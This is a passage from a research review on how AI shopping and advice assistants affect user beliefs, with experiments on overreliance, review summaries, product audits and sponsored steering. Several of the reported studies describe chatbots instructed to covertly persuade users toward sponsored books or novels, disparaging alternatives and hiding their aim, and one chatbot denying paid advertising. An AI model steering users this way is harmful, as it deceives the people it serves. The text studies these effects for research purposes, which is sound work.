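With real products, the assistant has to supply the facts itself, and participants can check other sources if the researcher allows it. But the researcher has less control. Some participants already know the products, and the researcher has to find facts that the assistant gets wrong instead of introducing errors deliberately.

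### Choosing a delivery car

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to imagine running a delivery service in a city. Each participant made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV was the one with the higher ratio of cargo space (with the rear seats folded down) to total length, because a delivery car should hold many packages and be easy to park.

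Some participants used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links to web pages. The others used an AI tool built on GPT-3.5, the most advanced model OpenAI offered to outside developers in spring 2023. The tool answered in sentences, gave no links and treated every question as a new one. Everyone had to search at least once per choice and could search up to ten times.

The first four pairs were drawn at random from eight popular SUVs, and the AI tool usually got these right. The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up instead of down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

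| Result | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, four easy pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, hard pair | 93% | 47% |
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

Both groups also gave the results high and almost identical reliability ratings. They did so after the fifth choice, when more than half of the AI tool's users had just picked the wrong car on its advice, apparently without realizing it.

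On the hard pair, 27 of the 51 people with the AI tool received a false comparison, and all 27 picked the wrong car. The other 24 received accurate information, and all of them picked the right one. Nobody who received a false answer asked again to check it. Researchers call accepting an assistant's wrong answer overreliance. With only 27 people, the true rate of acceptance could plausibly be as low as 90%, which would still be very high.

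Whether people saw the error depended on how they asked. Of the 30 people who asked a single question, 23 got a wrong answer, mostly after pasting in the question from the instructions. The other seven got a right answer, and most of them had reworded the question. All 11 people who made four or more searches got accurate answers. The tool made its errors when it handled the whole comparison at once, which was also its main attraction.

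### What the choices show about beliefs

Spatharioti and colleagues recorded which car people chose, but not what they believed about it. A wrong choice is still good evidence of a false belief, because the rule gave participants no other reason to pick that car. However, participants earned $4 whichever car they chose, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer.

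A right choice reveals less about a shopper's beliefs than a wrong one, because errors can leave the ranking of products unchanged. Suppose a shopper wants the car with the most cargo space for its length. With the seats folded, one car has 80 cubic feet of space and is 190 inches long, and another has 70 cubic feet and is 185 inches long. The first has the higher ratio, 0.42 against 0.38. If an assistant gives the seats-up figure for the first car only, say 45 cubic feet, its ratio drops to 0.24 and the shopper picks the wrong car. If the assistant makes the same mistake about both cars and gives 45 and 38, the ratios are 0.24 and 0.21. The shopper then picks the right car but has false beliefs about the cargo space of both, which will matter when they need to carry something large.

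The overall score also depends on how many hard questions the researcher includes. Over all five choices, people were right about 86% of the time with the AI tool and 92% with the search engine. But one pair in five was hard because the researchers made it so. If hard pairs made up a share h of all comparisons, the accuracy of the two groups would be:

AI tool = 95.3 − 48.3h

Search engine = 92.3 + 0.7h

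The two are equal when h is about 6%. Below that, people would choose better with the AI tool, and in half the time. The figure is only illustrative, because the AI tool's three-point lead on the easy pairs could be due to chance. But it shows why the experiment, which measures what people do when the assistant is wrong, can't settle whether they should use one. That also depends on how often the assistant is wrong, which other studies would have to measure.

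### Marking the numbers a model is unsure of

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues used these probabilities to warn people about doubtful numbers. In it, 120 people chose one SUV from each of three pairs, and the last pair was again a hard one. One group saw a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, a second group also saw the remaining numbers in green, and a third saw no colors. All three groups used an older model, GPT-3, because OpenAI did not supply the probabilities for GPT-3.5.

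| Result | No colors | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, hard pair | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average searches, hard pair | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rating of reliability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The colors worked by getting people to ask again. Without colors, most people decided after one question. In the two groups with colors, 31 people began the hard pair by asking for the whole comparison at once, and they asked 15 useful follow-up questions. The 24 people who began an easy pair the same way asked only five. People therefore did most of their extra checking where they needed it, though about half of the 31 still didn't check.

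None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, but all four averages were lower with colors than without. A developer who judged the versions by their ratings would have had no reason to add the colors, even though they doubled accuracy.

The experiment tested the colors under favorable conditions. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first question about the hard pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the correct answer. They also chose an error that the model was unsure about. When a model is confidently wrong, the number stays unmarked or turns green. If red marks appeared on only half of a model's errors, accuracy on hard questions would rise from 26% to about 41%, instead of about 55%. Even the 41% assumes that people wouldn't trust unmarked numbers more. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that a model's probabilities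 may not match how often it is right, especially after its developer has trained it on people's preferences.

### Which results still apply

We can't estimate how often today's assistants are wrong from the error rates of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The design still works, since a researcher only needs to find new facts that a current assistant gets wrong. People probably still respond to a specific, fluent and false answer much as they did then, though perhaps not entirely, since they have had three more years to learn that AI makes mistakes and many assistants now link to their sources. Spatharioti and colleagues suggest testing links as another way to reduce overreliance.

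The advantages in speed and satisfaction depend on the task. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, had residents of New York and New Jersey pick an event from several thousand real listings, with a chance of winning tickets to it. Participants used ordinary filters, an AI chat or both. Those with only the chat took 26% longer than the others and rated both the search and their chosen event lower. People with both tools valued their event about 22% more than people with only the chat. GPT-5.4 did no better than the much older GPT-4.1 mini.

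The chat did as well as the filters for people looking for a particular artist, team or venue. It did worse for people browsing, partly because they couldn't see what kinds of events were available. The car shoppers had an exact question, so they resemble the first group.

Allu and Kagan conclude that platforms can rely on satisfaction surveys to evaluate AI search, because survey results mostly matched how much people would pay for their event. That is reasonable for a night out, where the standard is how much the user values the event. In the car experiment, a platform using the same method would have picked the tool that left 53% of its users with the wrong car on the hard pair.

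### AI summaries of product reviews

Some online shops now show an AI-written summary alongside customer reviews. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether summaries keep the tone of the original text, and whether a change of tone affects what people buy. Summaries are measured against what the reviewer wrote, so a faithful summary of a mistaken review would pass.

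GPT-4o mini labeled the tone of each original text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases on average. That figure combines product reviews with news interviews, and the rates for the individual models imply an average of about 22% for reviews alone.

Some of these changes may be labeling errors. Alessa and colleagues told a peer reviewer that GPT-4o mini matched customers' own star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If GPT-4o mini mislabeled 8% of texts at random, about 15% of the summaries that kept their tone would look changed, which is close to the total rate of change found for three of the models. The true share of such errors is probably lower, because a summary repeats much of the review's wording and GPT-4o mini would tend to mislabel both in the same way.

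A summary can also change a review's tone without misleading anyone. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, a July 2025 version of the study, gives the example of a Samsung tablet review in which the customer praises the tablet at length, lists its faults and ends by returning it. GPT-4o mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary includes the return, so its readers would still have an accurate belief about the most important point.

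The study's most quoted figure, that models invented answers to 60.33% of questions, comes from questions about political news from after the models' training. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* incorrectly reports that AI "hallucinated 60% of the time when queried about the products". The researchers showed each model a true news item and a version that stated the opposite, and asked whether each was true. In the July version, Llama-3-8B judged both correctly for 21% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. This shows that a model without access to the news can't report it and may answer without indicating this. The test doesn't measure how often a shopping assistant invents a product's features.

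Alessa and colleagues added a test of purchases after a peer reviewer objected that they hadn't shown an effect on decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of reviews for products such as headsets and radios. The researchers selected summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. People who read the summaries chose the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

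The published abstract describes this as being "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms. Half of the participants wanted products with lukewarm or bad reviews. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers, which would explain that share, since people with no preference would pick each one half of the time.

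The result applies only to the worst AI summaries. In the July version, only about 4% of the summaries of electronics reviews turned a review that wasn't positive into a positive one. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average increase would be 1.3 points. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which might put buyers off. The slide deck *Soft Deception by Design* reports the opposite, that AI review summaries systematically make products sound better. The direction of the change may well vary with the model and the product.

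The reported outcomes of the purchase test are choices and prices, not beliefs. Readers of a summary may have wrongly believed the reviewer liked the headlamp, or they may have found a short text more appealing than a long one. Asking them "Would this reviewer buy it again?" would have helped separate these explanations, as would adding a third group that read an accurate summary of the same review. Russo and colleagues made a similar comparison between misleading ads and corrected ones.

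Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, came close to measuring accuracy in an experiment with 278 people and four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. They altered real AI summaries to create positive and negative versions with the same structure. For example, one version described the camera's autofocus as fast and the other as slow. Participants saw the product description, then the AI summary and the customer reviews in either order, and at each stage reported how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. Negative summaries changed their answers more than positive ones, and a summary had more influence when it came before the reviews. Because the two versions contradict each other about facts, the researchers could also have asked whether customers found the autofocus fast and scored the answers for accuracy.

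Participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, even when the summary had influenced them more. People therefore can't reliably report how much a summary has affected them.

### How often assistants get products wrong

Researchers audit AI assistants to measure how often they are wrong, checking the assistants' answers to many questions against known facts. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, November 2026) presents an audit and a framework of 19 ways advice can fail.

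The framework follows the steps an adviser must take. Suppose a parent asks for a car that seats six, costs at most $20,000 and is either an SUV or a minivan. The assistant may misread the request, or record it correctly and then search for cars with five seats. It may turn "SUV or minivan" into "SUV only", or assume that a buyer who mentions harsh winters requires all-wheel drive. It may fail to think of any suitable car, rule out a good one, or keep an unsuitable one. Finally, it may weigh the remaining cars badly. Each failure needs a different fix, and an auditor who records only that the recommendation was wrong can't tell which fix to try.

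Hallak and colleagues tested whether the cars that seven AI models recommended met Reddit users' stated drivetrain or transmission requirements, such as four-wheel drive or a manual gearbox. They used 149 requests and three answers from each model, and checked the answers against government records and manufacturers' specifications.

| Model | Meets the requirement | Conflicts with it | Unresolved or other |
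|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 0 | 367 |
| Claude Opus | 44 | 0 | 403 |
| Llama-70B | 62 | 6 | 379 |
| Mistral-14B | 18 | 17 | 412 |
| **All seven models** | **356** | **34** | **2,739** |

The 34 conflicts are 1.1% of all answers, but 8.7% of the answers that the researchers could judge. Neither figure is a good estimate of the true error rate, because the researchers couldn't tell whether almost nine in ten answers were right or wrong. GPT-5 had no conflicts in 80 judged answers, which is encouraging, but its true rate could still be as high as nearly 4%, or somewhat higher because several answers could come from the same request. A similar check of headphones found no conflicts in 795 judged answers. None of these checks covered price or most other features.

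The researchers couldn't resolve many answers because they couldn't tell exactly which version of a car the answer referred to, and the same car may come with two-wheel or four-wheel drive. Shoppers face the same problem. If they ask for four-wheel drive and the assistant names a car without the version, they may assume that every version has it.

In another test, models had to pick the product that matched a shopping search from four titles, one labeled an exact match and three labeled irrelevant. Claude missed it in 26.4% of 500 searches and GPT-5 in 29.8%, compared with 75% for random guessing. These rates are higher than those in the car audit, but they probably overstate the models' mistakes because the researchers cut titles off after 120 characters and counted unusable answers as misses, and some labels were wrong.

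Comparing an assistant's advice with what people recommended avoids these difficulties but doesn't show whether the advice was good. GPT-5 named one of the cars in Reddit users' replies only 24.8% of the time, but a Honda Odyssey isn't a mistake just because the replies mentioned a Toyota Sienna, and the person who suggested the Sienna may have been wrong. When Hallak and colleagues showed six models their own choice of car and a Reddit alternative, without revealing which was which, the models consistently preferred the alternative in only 1.9% to 6.5% of cases. This test measures whether a model's choices are consistent, which helps identify unstable advice but can't establish that the advice was good.

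### From wrong answers to false beliefs

As the breakdown for the Brindle's warranty showed, the rate of false beliefs depends on how many users receive each answer and how many of those users end up with a false belief. Even a perfect audit of the answers therefore wouldn't give that rate.

An audit helps to estimate the share of users who receive each answer only if the auditor asks what users ask. In the car experiment, the AI tool always gave the same answer to the same question, and 53% of users received a false answer. An auditor would have found an error every time by pasting in the wording that misled most of the single-question users, but probably none by looking up each measurement separately. Similarly, an audit based on Reddit posts, whose authors often explain their needs in detail, may not predict the answer to a short query like "good 4x4 under 20k".

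An audit doesn't measure how many readers end up wrong. In the car experiment, everyone who received the false comparison acted on it. If links to sources had led a third of them to notice the mistake, the share of users who chose the wrong car would have dropped from 53% to 35%, with the same answers from the tool. People can also end up wrong after an answer that an auditor would pass, such as one that leaves out an important exclusion.

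Researchers can use the same answers for an audit and a belief test. They could give people some of the requests and recommendations that Hallak and colleagues collected, let them look things up as they normally would, and ask whether the recommended car has four-wheel drive. With the 34 conflicts, they could measure how often readers accept a recommendation that breaks their own requirement. They could also use the unresolved answers that don't name a version to find out what people assume when the assistant omits that detail.

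## Experiments that record choices but not beliefs

In the delivery-car experiment, a wrong choice was good evidence of a false belief because the rule allowed only one right answer. Most experiments on AI shopping advice have no such rule. They study commercial steering, in which an assistant promotes certain products because a seller benefits, and record whether people choose those products. Because people's tastes differ, a choice alone can't show whether the assistant misinformed the person who made it.

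### Five ways to promote an e-book

Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each pick one book to receive after the study. The catalog held 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Each time a participant searched or asked for suggestions, the program marked a random fifth of the results as sponsored. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere.

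One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot, which ran on a recent model from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), Alibaba (Qwen3 235b) or DeepSeek (v3.2). In the placement group, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described it as neutrally as the others. In the persuasion group, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored book without revealing that it was doing so. The labels group faced the same persuasion, but with a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In the concealment group, the researchers told the model to persuade so subtly that nobody would notice.

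| Result | Search | Placement | Persuasion | Labels | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% | 55.5% | 40.7% |
| Kept the book instead of taking $1 | 33.1% | 30.3% | 37.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |
| Change in keeping after debriefing (points) | −1.2 | −3.2 | −5.2 | −5.0 | −5.2 |
| Noticed any bias | 11.7% | 10.7% | 22.3% | 39.9% | 14.6% |
| Detection accuracy | 2.9% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 35.1% | 9.5% |
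| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| Confidence that the book fits (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.84 | 3.79 | 3.78 | 3.76 |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of sponsored choices, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Results did not differ significantly among the five models.

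The models seldom used plainly false praise, such as an invented award, to promote sponsored books. Such praise was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of the others, while praise that nobody could check against the catalog was 43 points more common. The models also added caveats and warnings to the other books far more often, and their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them were the two tactics most closely associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. The models chose their own tactics, so this association doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices. But it suggests that readers were most at risk of false beliefs about the books they turned down.

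### Misled, or content with the book?

The 61.2% could mean that the chatbot gave people false beliefs about the books, or that it drew their attention to books they were happy to have. Salvi and colleagues lean toward the second explanation because people in the persuasion group, when offered a dollar for their book, kept it at least as often as people in the search and placement groups. They conclude that the persuasion produced "genuine conviction".

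The keep-or-cash results rule out the possibility that people persuaded to choose a sponsored book felt stuck with a poor one and were 10 points less likely to keep it. Compared with neutral placement, persuasion led about 34% of people to a sponsored book they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. A 10-point drop among them would have lowered the whole group's keep rate by about 3 points. The group's keep rate was instead 7 points higher, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 2 points.

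But a successful deception would also produce conviction. Participants made the choice minutes after the conversation, before reading any of the book, so the choice measured how good they expected the book to be. Someone who wants a happy ending and wrongly believes the book has one will turn down the dollar. The question about how well the book fits has the same weakness.

The experiment also let participants trade their book only for a dollar, not for one of the other books. Suppose a reader would get $4 worth of enjoyment from one novel and $2 worth from another, and the chatbot makes the first sound dull. The reader takes the second and refuses the dollar. They are $2 worse off, but the experiment counts them as standing by their choice. This matters because the models talked down the other books so heavily.

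Random sponsorship settles part of the question. On average, the sponsored book suited the reader no better than the other four that the program had found with it, so the chatbot can't have won people over by finding them better books. Whether the steering cost them anything depends on how well they would have chosen without it. Suppose a reader would enjoy five books to different degrees, scored from 1 to 5. Given neutral descriptions, the reader picks the favorite with probability q and otherwise picks at random:

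Average enjoyment with neutral descriptions = 5q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 2q

A reader who always takes the sponsored book gets 3 points on average, so steering lowers their average by 2q compared with neutral descriptions. If neutral descriptions are so uninformative that people choose blindly, q is 0 and they lose nothing. If q is 0.5, they lose one point. The share of sponsored choices would be the same in both cases, and none of the study's questions measure q.

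Even if we knew that people's choices left them worse off, that wouldn't show that any of them held a false belief. A reader could understand all five books and still choose the one the chatbot praised. To detect false beliefs, researchers would need to ask people what they believed about the books.

### What changed after the debriefing

After the first keep-or-cash decision, the researchers told participants what the study was about and which books had been sponsored, then let them decide again. In the persuasion group, 26 people switched from the book to the dollar, about one in six of those who had kept their book, and 5 switched the other way.

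These people did not necessarily realize they had been misled. The keep rate also fell by 3.2 points in the placement group, where the chatbot had described every book neutrally. It fell about 2 points more with persuasion, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the labels group, it fell by 5.0 points even though participants already knew that the chatbot was promoting some books. Resentment at taking part in a study of manipulation could explain much of these drops.

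The debriefing also gave people new information about the assistant rather than the book. Buyers in Liang and colleagues' marketplace, by contrast, learned about the item itself before deciding whether to return it. Someone who wrongly thought a novel was a stand-alone story would still have thought so after the debriefing. Reading the book would have corrected them, but logistical problems kept the researchers from delivering the books, so they paid people the retail price instead.

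The steering did not show up in users' ratings. All four chat groups rated the experience higher than the search group did, although only the placement and persuasion groups were clearly ahead on a broader satisfaction scale. The placement and persuasion chatbots both scored 4.16 for the experience, so a company that relied on this score would have seen no difference between a neutral chatbot and one that redirected a third of its users.

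### Noticing the promotion

The only beliefs these experiments score for accuracy are beliefs about what the assistant was promoting. Salvi and colleagues first asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books the assistant had seemed to favor. Detection accuracy is the share of those picks that were actually sponsored, and participants who said they noticed no bias scored zero.

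In the persuasion group, 22.3% of people noticed bias and about 80% of their picks were right, for an overall rate of 17.9%. Most people who failed had suspected nothing, rather than suspecting the wrong book. With concealment, the share who noticed any bias was not clearly higher than in the placement group.

The labels group's score of 35.1% is surprisingly low, given that the answer was on the screen. The question's wording may partly explain this. Someone who saw the labels and thought of them as ordinary advertising could honestly say they had noticed no bias, and would score zero. Asking everyone "Which of these books were sponsored?" would be better. The scoring also doesn't penalize omissions, so a person who saw three sponsored books and named only one would get full marks.

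Participants in an earlier experiment detected the steering much more often. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in the United Kingdom spend ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers told the assistant to subtly steer half of the participants toward each novel without lying. Participants then said which novel they would buy, though no money changed hands.

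Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choices of about 36% of people. This figure compares steering in opposite directions, so the effect relative to a neutral assistant would be smaller, perhaps about half if the steering was equally strong both ways. It isn't directly comparable to the 34-point gap between persuasion and placement in the e-book study, which measures something different.

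About 61% of participants said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of those named the right book. Participants had more help than the e-book readers, because the instructions told them that the assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they had a chance to win £2 for identifying the steering correctly. No group used a neutral assistant, so "yes" was the right answer for everyone. Some of the 61% may just have been suspicious, and the study can't show how many people would have accused an honest assistant.

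People who noticed the steering still leaned toward the promoted novel, though perhaps less than those who didn't. One conversation in the study shows that a person can gain an accurate belief and still be steered. A participant who liked fantasy and crime novels asked whether *Kafka on the Shore* belonged to a series. The assistant correctly answered that it didn't, then suggested that *Norwegian Wood*, the book it was promoting, might offer a more complete story. The participant ended up better informed about *Kafka on the Shore* but leaning toward *Norwegian Wood*, which has none of the fantasy they had asked for.

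People can also see a promoted product without recognizing it as an advertisement. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. One group used an ordinary version, another used a version that worked products into its answers, and a third used that same version with a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an ad. Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link missed it, and only four people clicked on it.

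Some participants mistook the advertisers' links for references. This false belief about why a link is there could make the claims around it seem better supported than they are. Participants rated GPT-4o with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than GPT-4o without ads, but the differences are uncertain because each group had about 30 people. Asking the chatbot directly did not reliably reveal the advertising, since one participant reported that it had denied being paid to advertise. Tang and colleagues did not have people choose a product or answer factual questions about one, so the study measures how people saw the assistant and the ads, but not what they learned about the products.

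### Labels and disclosed instructions

In the e-book experiment, the warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, from 61.2% to 55.5%, with a margin of error from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Chance alone would produce 20% sponsored choices. Measured from that baseline, the warning and labels may have removed more than a third of the persuasion's effect, or they may have done nothing. The two groups also came from separate studies about two weeks apart, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

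A more detailed disclosure worked better in an experiment on politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been persuasive. All participants talked to the same chatbot, but they received different information about it:

| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
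|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label identifying it as an AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus its aim and instructions | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing from the label that identified the chatbot as an AI, since at least 98% of those who saw no label also knew they had been talking to an AI. This matters for policy because the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to give users this information since August 2, 2026. The fuller disclosure included the position the chatbot would argue for, a quotation of its instructions, and the fact that it had been told to hide its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested these elements together, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

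A "Sponsored" label falls between these two disclosures because it identifies the product that benefits but not how the sponsorship affects the text. The e-book readers also received a general warning about promotion, but they never saw the instruction to "make sponsored products significantly more attractive". Showing it to them might have had a larger effect, or it might have changed little, because someone who needs a novel and has no strong preference has less reason to resist a sales pitch than someone who already holds a view on taxes. Testing the fuller disclosure in the e-book shop would show which.

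Halving a chatbot's persuasive effect with a disclosure doesn't necessarily make people's beliefs more accurate. The political chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence. Suppose nine of its ten claims are true, and the disclosure leads people to discount all ten equally. They avoid one false belief but learn less from the nine true claims. People who saw the disclosure reported arguing back more in their heads, which could have helped them reject the weak claims in particular. The study mainly measured support for the policy, so its results can't distinguish careful scrutiny from blanket distrust.

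### Tracking what people do next

Experiments can't show how often people act on an assistant's advice in ordinary life. In 2026, Scrunch AI, a company that analyzes how AI affects consumers, published two studies of volunteers who let a panel provider record their browsing and their conversations with AI assistants. The company does not disclose how many people took part, so readers have to rely on the reported margins of error.

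The main difficulty is that people often talk to assistants about brands they already use. Someone who asks about a Netflix download will probably visit Netflix that week whatever the assistant answers. Iannelli and Ai (2026) found in *From Prompt to Purchase* that visits to a brand's site were above normal in the three days before an assistant mentioned the brand. Counting every visit after a mention would therefore credit the assistant with visits by existing customers.

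To deal with this, they looked at recommendations to people who had shown no recent interest in the brand, and compared each person's behavior in the following week with their behavior two to four weeks earlier. The share who searched for the brand rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. Visits to the brand's own site rose from 3.1% to 5.5%, and visits to its pages at retailers from 0.8% to 1.8%. Interest in the whole category might have explained these increases, so they also checked similar brands that the same answer had left out. Searches for those rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

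The second study, *Straight to the Product* (2026), tracked visits to individual product pages at twenty large retailers. Iannelli and Ai report that when an assistant named a specific product, visits to that product's page within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. On days when these shoppers opened any product page at the store, 44% saw a product from their own answer. When the researchers substituted an answer given to someone else about the same store and kind of product, the share fell to 1.5%. They found no rise in visits at times when the same people were equally active online but had received no such answer.

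These comparisons make it hard to attribute the pattern to general browsing or popular products, but they can't rule out a specific intention that formed just before the conversation. For example, a runner who heard a friend praise a watch at lunch might ask an assistant about it and then visit its page, but would have visited the page anyway. Cases like this can't account for most of the visits, because shoppers had named only 8% of the matched products themselves earlier in the conversation. Iannelli and Ai suggest a cleaner test, in which an assistant names one of several suitable products at random.

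Even a perfect test of that kind would measure influence rather than accuracy. The second study opens with an invented shopper who wants a running watch with at least 30 hours of GPS. Suppose the assistant recommends a watch that lasts only 20 hours and says it meets the requirement. A record of page visits would look the same whether a shopper opened the product page to buy the watch, because they believed the claim, or to check the claim, because they doubted it.

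Neither study includes purchases. Purchase data would separate shoppers who read "20 hours" on the page and left from those who bought, but it wouldn't separate buyers who never noticed the figure from buyers who knew it and decided that 20 hours was enough. About 98 in 100 answers also led to no visit to the named product that day, and some of those shoppers may have left with a false belief too.

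Iannelli and Ai propose evaluating shopping assistants by "product follow-through", the share of answers that lead to a visit to the named product. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but an assistant that exaggerates a watch's battery life could easily get more visits than one that describes it accurately. A developer who optimized for follow-through alone would have the same incentive to oversell as one who optimized for ratings.

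### Questions that would measure belief

Each of these designs needs only a few additional questions.

| Design | Question to add | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an e-book | What is this book's average reader rating, and is it part of a series? | Catalog and publisher's page |
| Choosing between two novels | Which of them includes supernatural events? | The novels |
| Ads in everyday tasks | Why did the answer mention this brand? | The advertising system's records |
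| Persuasion about policy | Are these ten claims about the policy true? | Official statistics and published research |
| Browsing panel | How long does the watch's GPS last? | Manufacturer's specifications |

Werner and colleagues did ask two factual questions, mainly to keep people engaged. They asked what reminds the narrator of *Norwegian Wood* of his past and what Kafka is searching for. They had told the assistant to mention both answers, and they don't report the scores. High scores would show that participants had paid attention, but neither fact would help a reader decide between the novels. A question about supernatural events would have been more useful, because those events matter to a fantasy reader and an assistant promoting the realistic novel has a reason to play them down.

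In the e-book experiment, the questions should cover both the chosen book and one the person turned down, since much of the models' persuasion consisted of disparaging the alternatives. Suppose people overestimate the ratings of sponsored books by 0.3 stars and underestimate those of the others by 0.2. Because the experiment assigned sponsorship at random, the researchers could attribute the half-star gap to the promotion. If the persuasion group instead knew the facts about both books as well as the placement group did, the chatbot would have changed people's choices without making them less accurate about those facts.

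To find out whether people were content with their books, the researchers would need to deliver the books and ask for a rating a month later. They would also have to follow up with people who gave up after a chapter, since people who finish a book are more likely to have enjoyed it.

For the browsing panel, the timing of the question matters most. Asking about the GPS right after the answer would measure what the assistant led the person to believe. Asking after they visited the store would show whether the product page corrected that belief. Asking the same person at both times would prompt them to check, so the researchers should randomly assign each person to one time or the other. Some people should get the question later even if they never visit the store, because those who do visit may already have been more doubtful.

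## Belief tests from health, politics and problem solving

Researchers who study advice about health, politics and technical problems already ask many of the questions that shopping experiments leave out. They test what people believe after consulting an assistant, and often before, and compare the answers with known facts. With small changes, most of their designs would work for products, though their results don't always apply to shopping.

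### Good answers that people don't take away

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems that someone might face at home. For each of the ten scenarios, participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

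Some participants consulted a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
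| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Much of the first drop happened because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

The second drop happened because people didn't pick out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

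The control group was more likely than the group with an assistant to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of the group with an assistant succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. They were right about 43% of the time, compared with 56% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing.

A product study could copy this design almost exactly. The researcher would write a brief describing the shopper with the carpeted flat, give the assistant the whole brief, and ask whether the Brindle, which lasts 12 minutes on full power, is suitable. Shoppers would then get the same brief and question the assistant in their own words. If the assistant answers correctly from the full brief but not in conversation, shoppers are probably failing to mention the carpet, and the developer should make the assistant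 ask about floors. If the assistant answers correctly in conversation but shoppers don't believe or remember the answer, the developer should improve the wording of its answers.

The percentages are unlikely to carry over. All three models are much weaker than today's, which may be better at asking for missing details. Shoppers also know their budget and the size of their flat, whereas patients often can't tell which symptoms matter. But a shopper may not know that carpet needs full power, much as a patient may not know to mention a stiff neck.

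Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly. A developer who had tested the models only on simulated users would have missed most of the difficulty that real users had.

### Learning to distrust a bad assistant

People might be able to protect themselves by learning which assistants to ignore. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

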